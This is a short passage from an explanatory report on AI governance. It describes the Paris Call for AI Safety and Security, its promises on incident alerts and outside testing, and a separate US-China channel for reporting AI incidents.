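Governments have also opened channels outside the Network. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US and China did not sign. They have a separate dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which the US announced in September, according to Axios (2026). Press accounts of the Paris Call and the dialogue mention no agreed test. The incident channel may not need one, because each government can tell the other what a model did without agreeing on how to score it.
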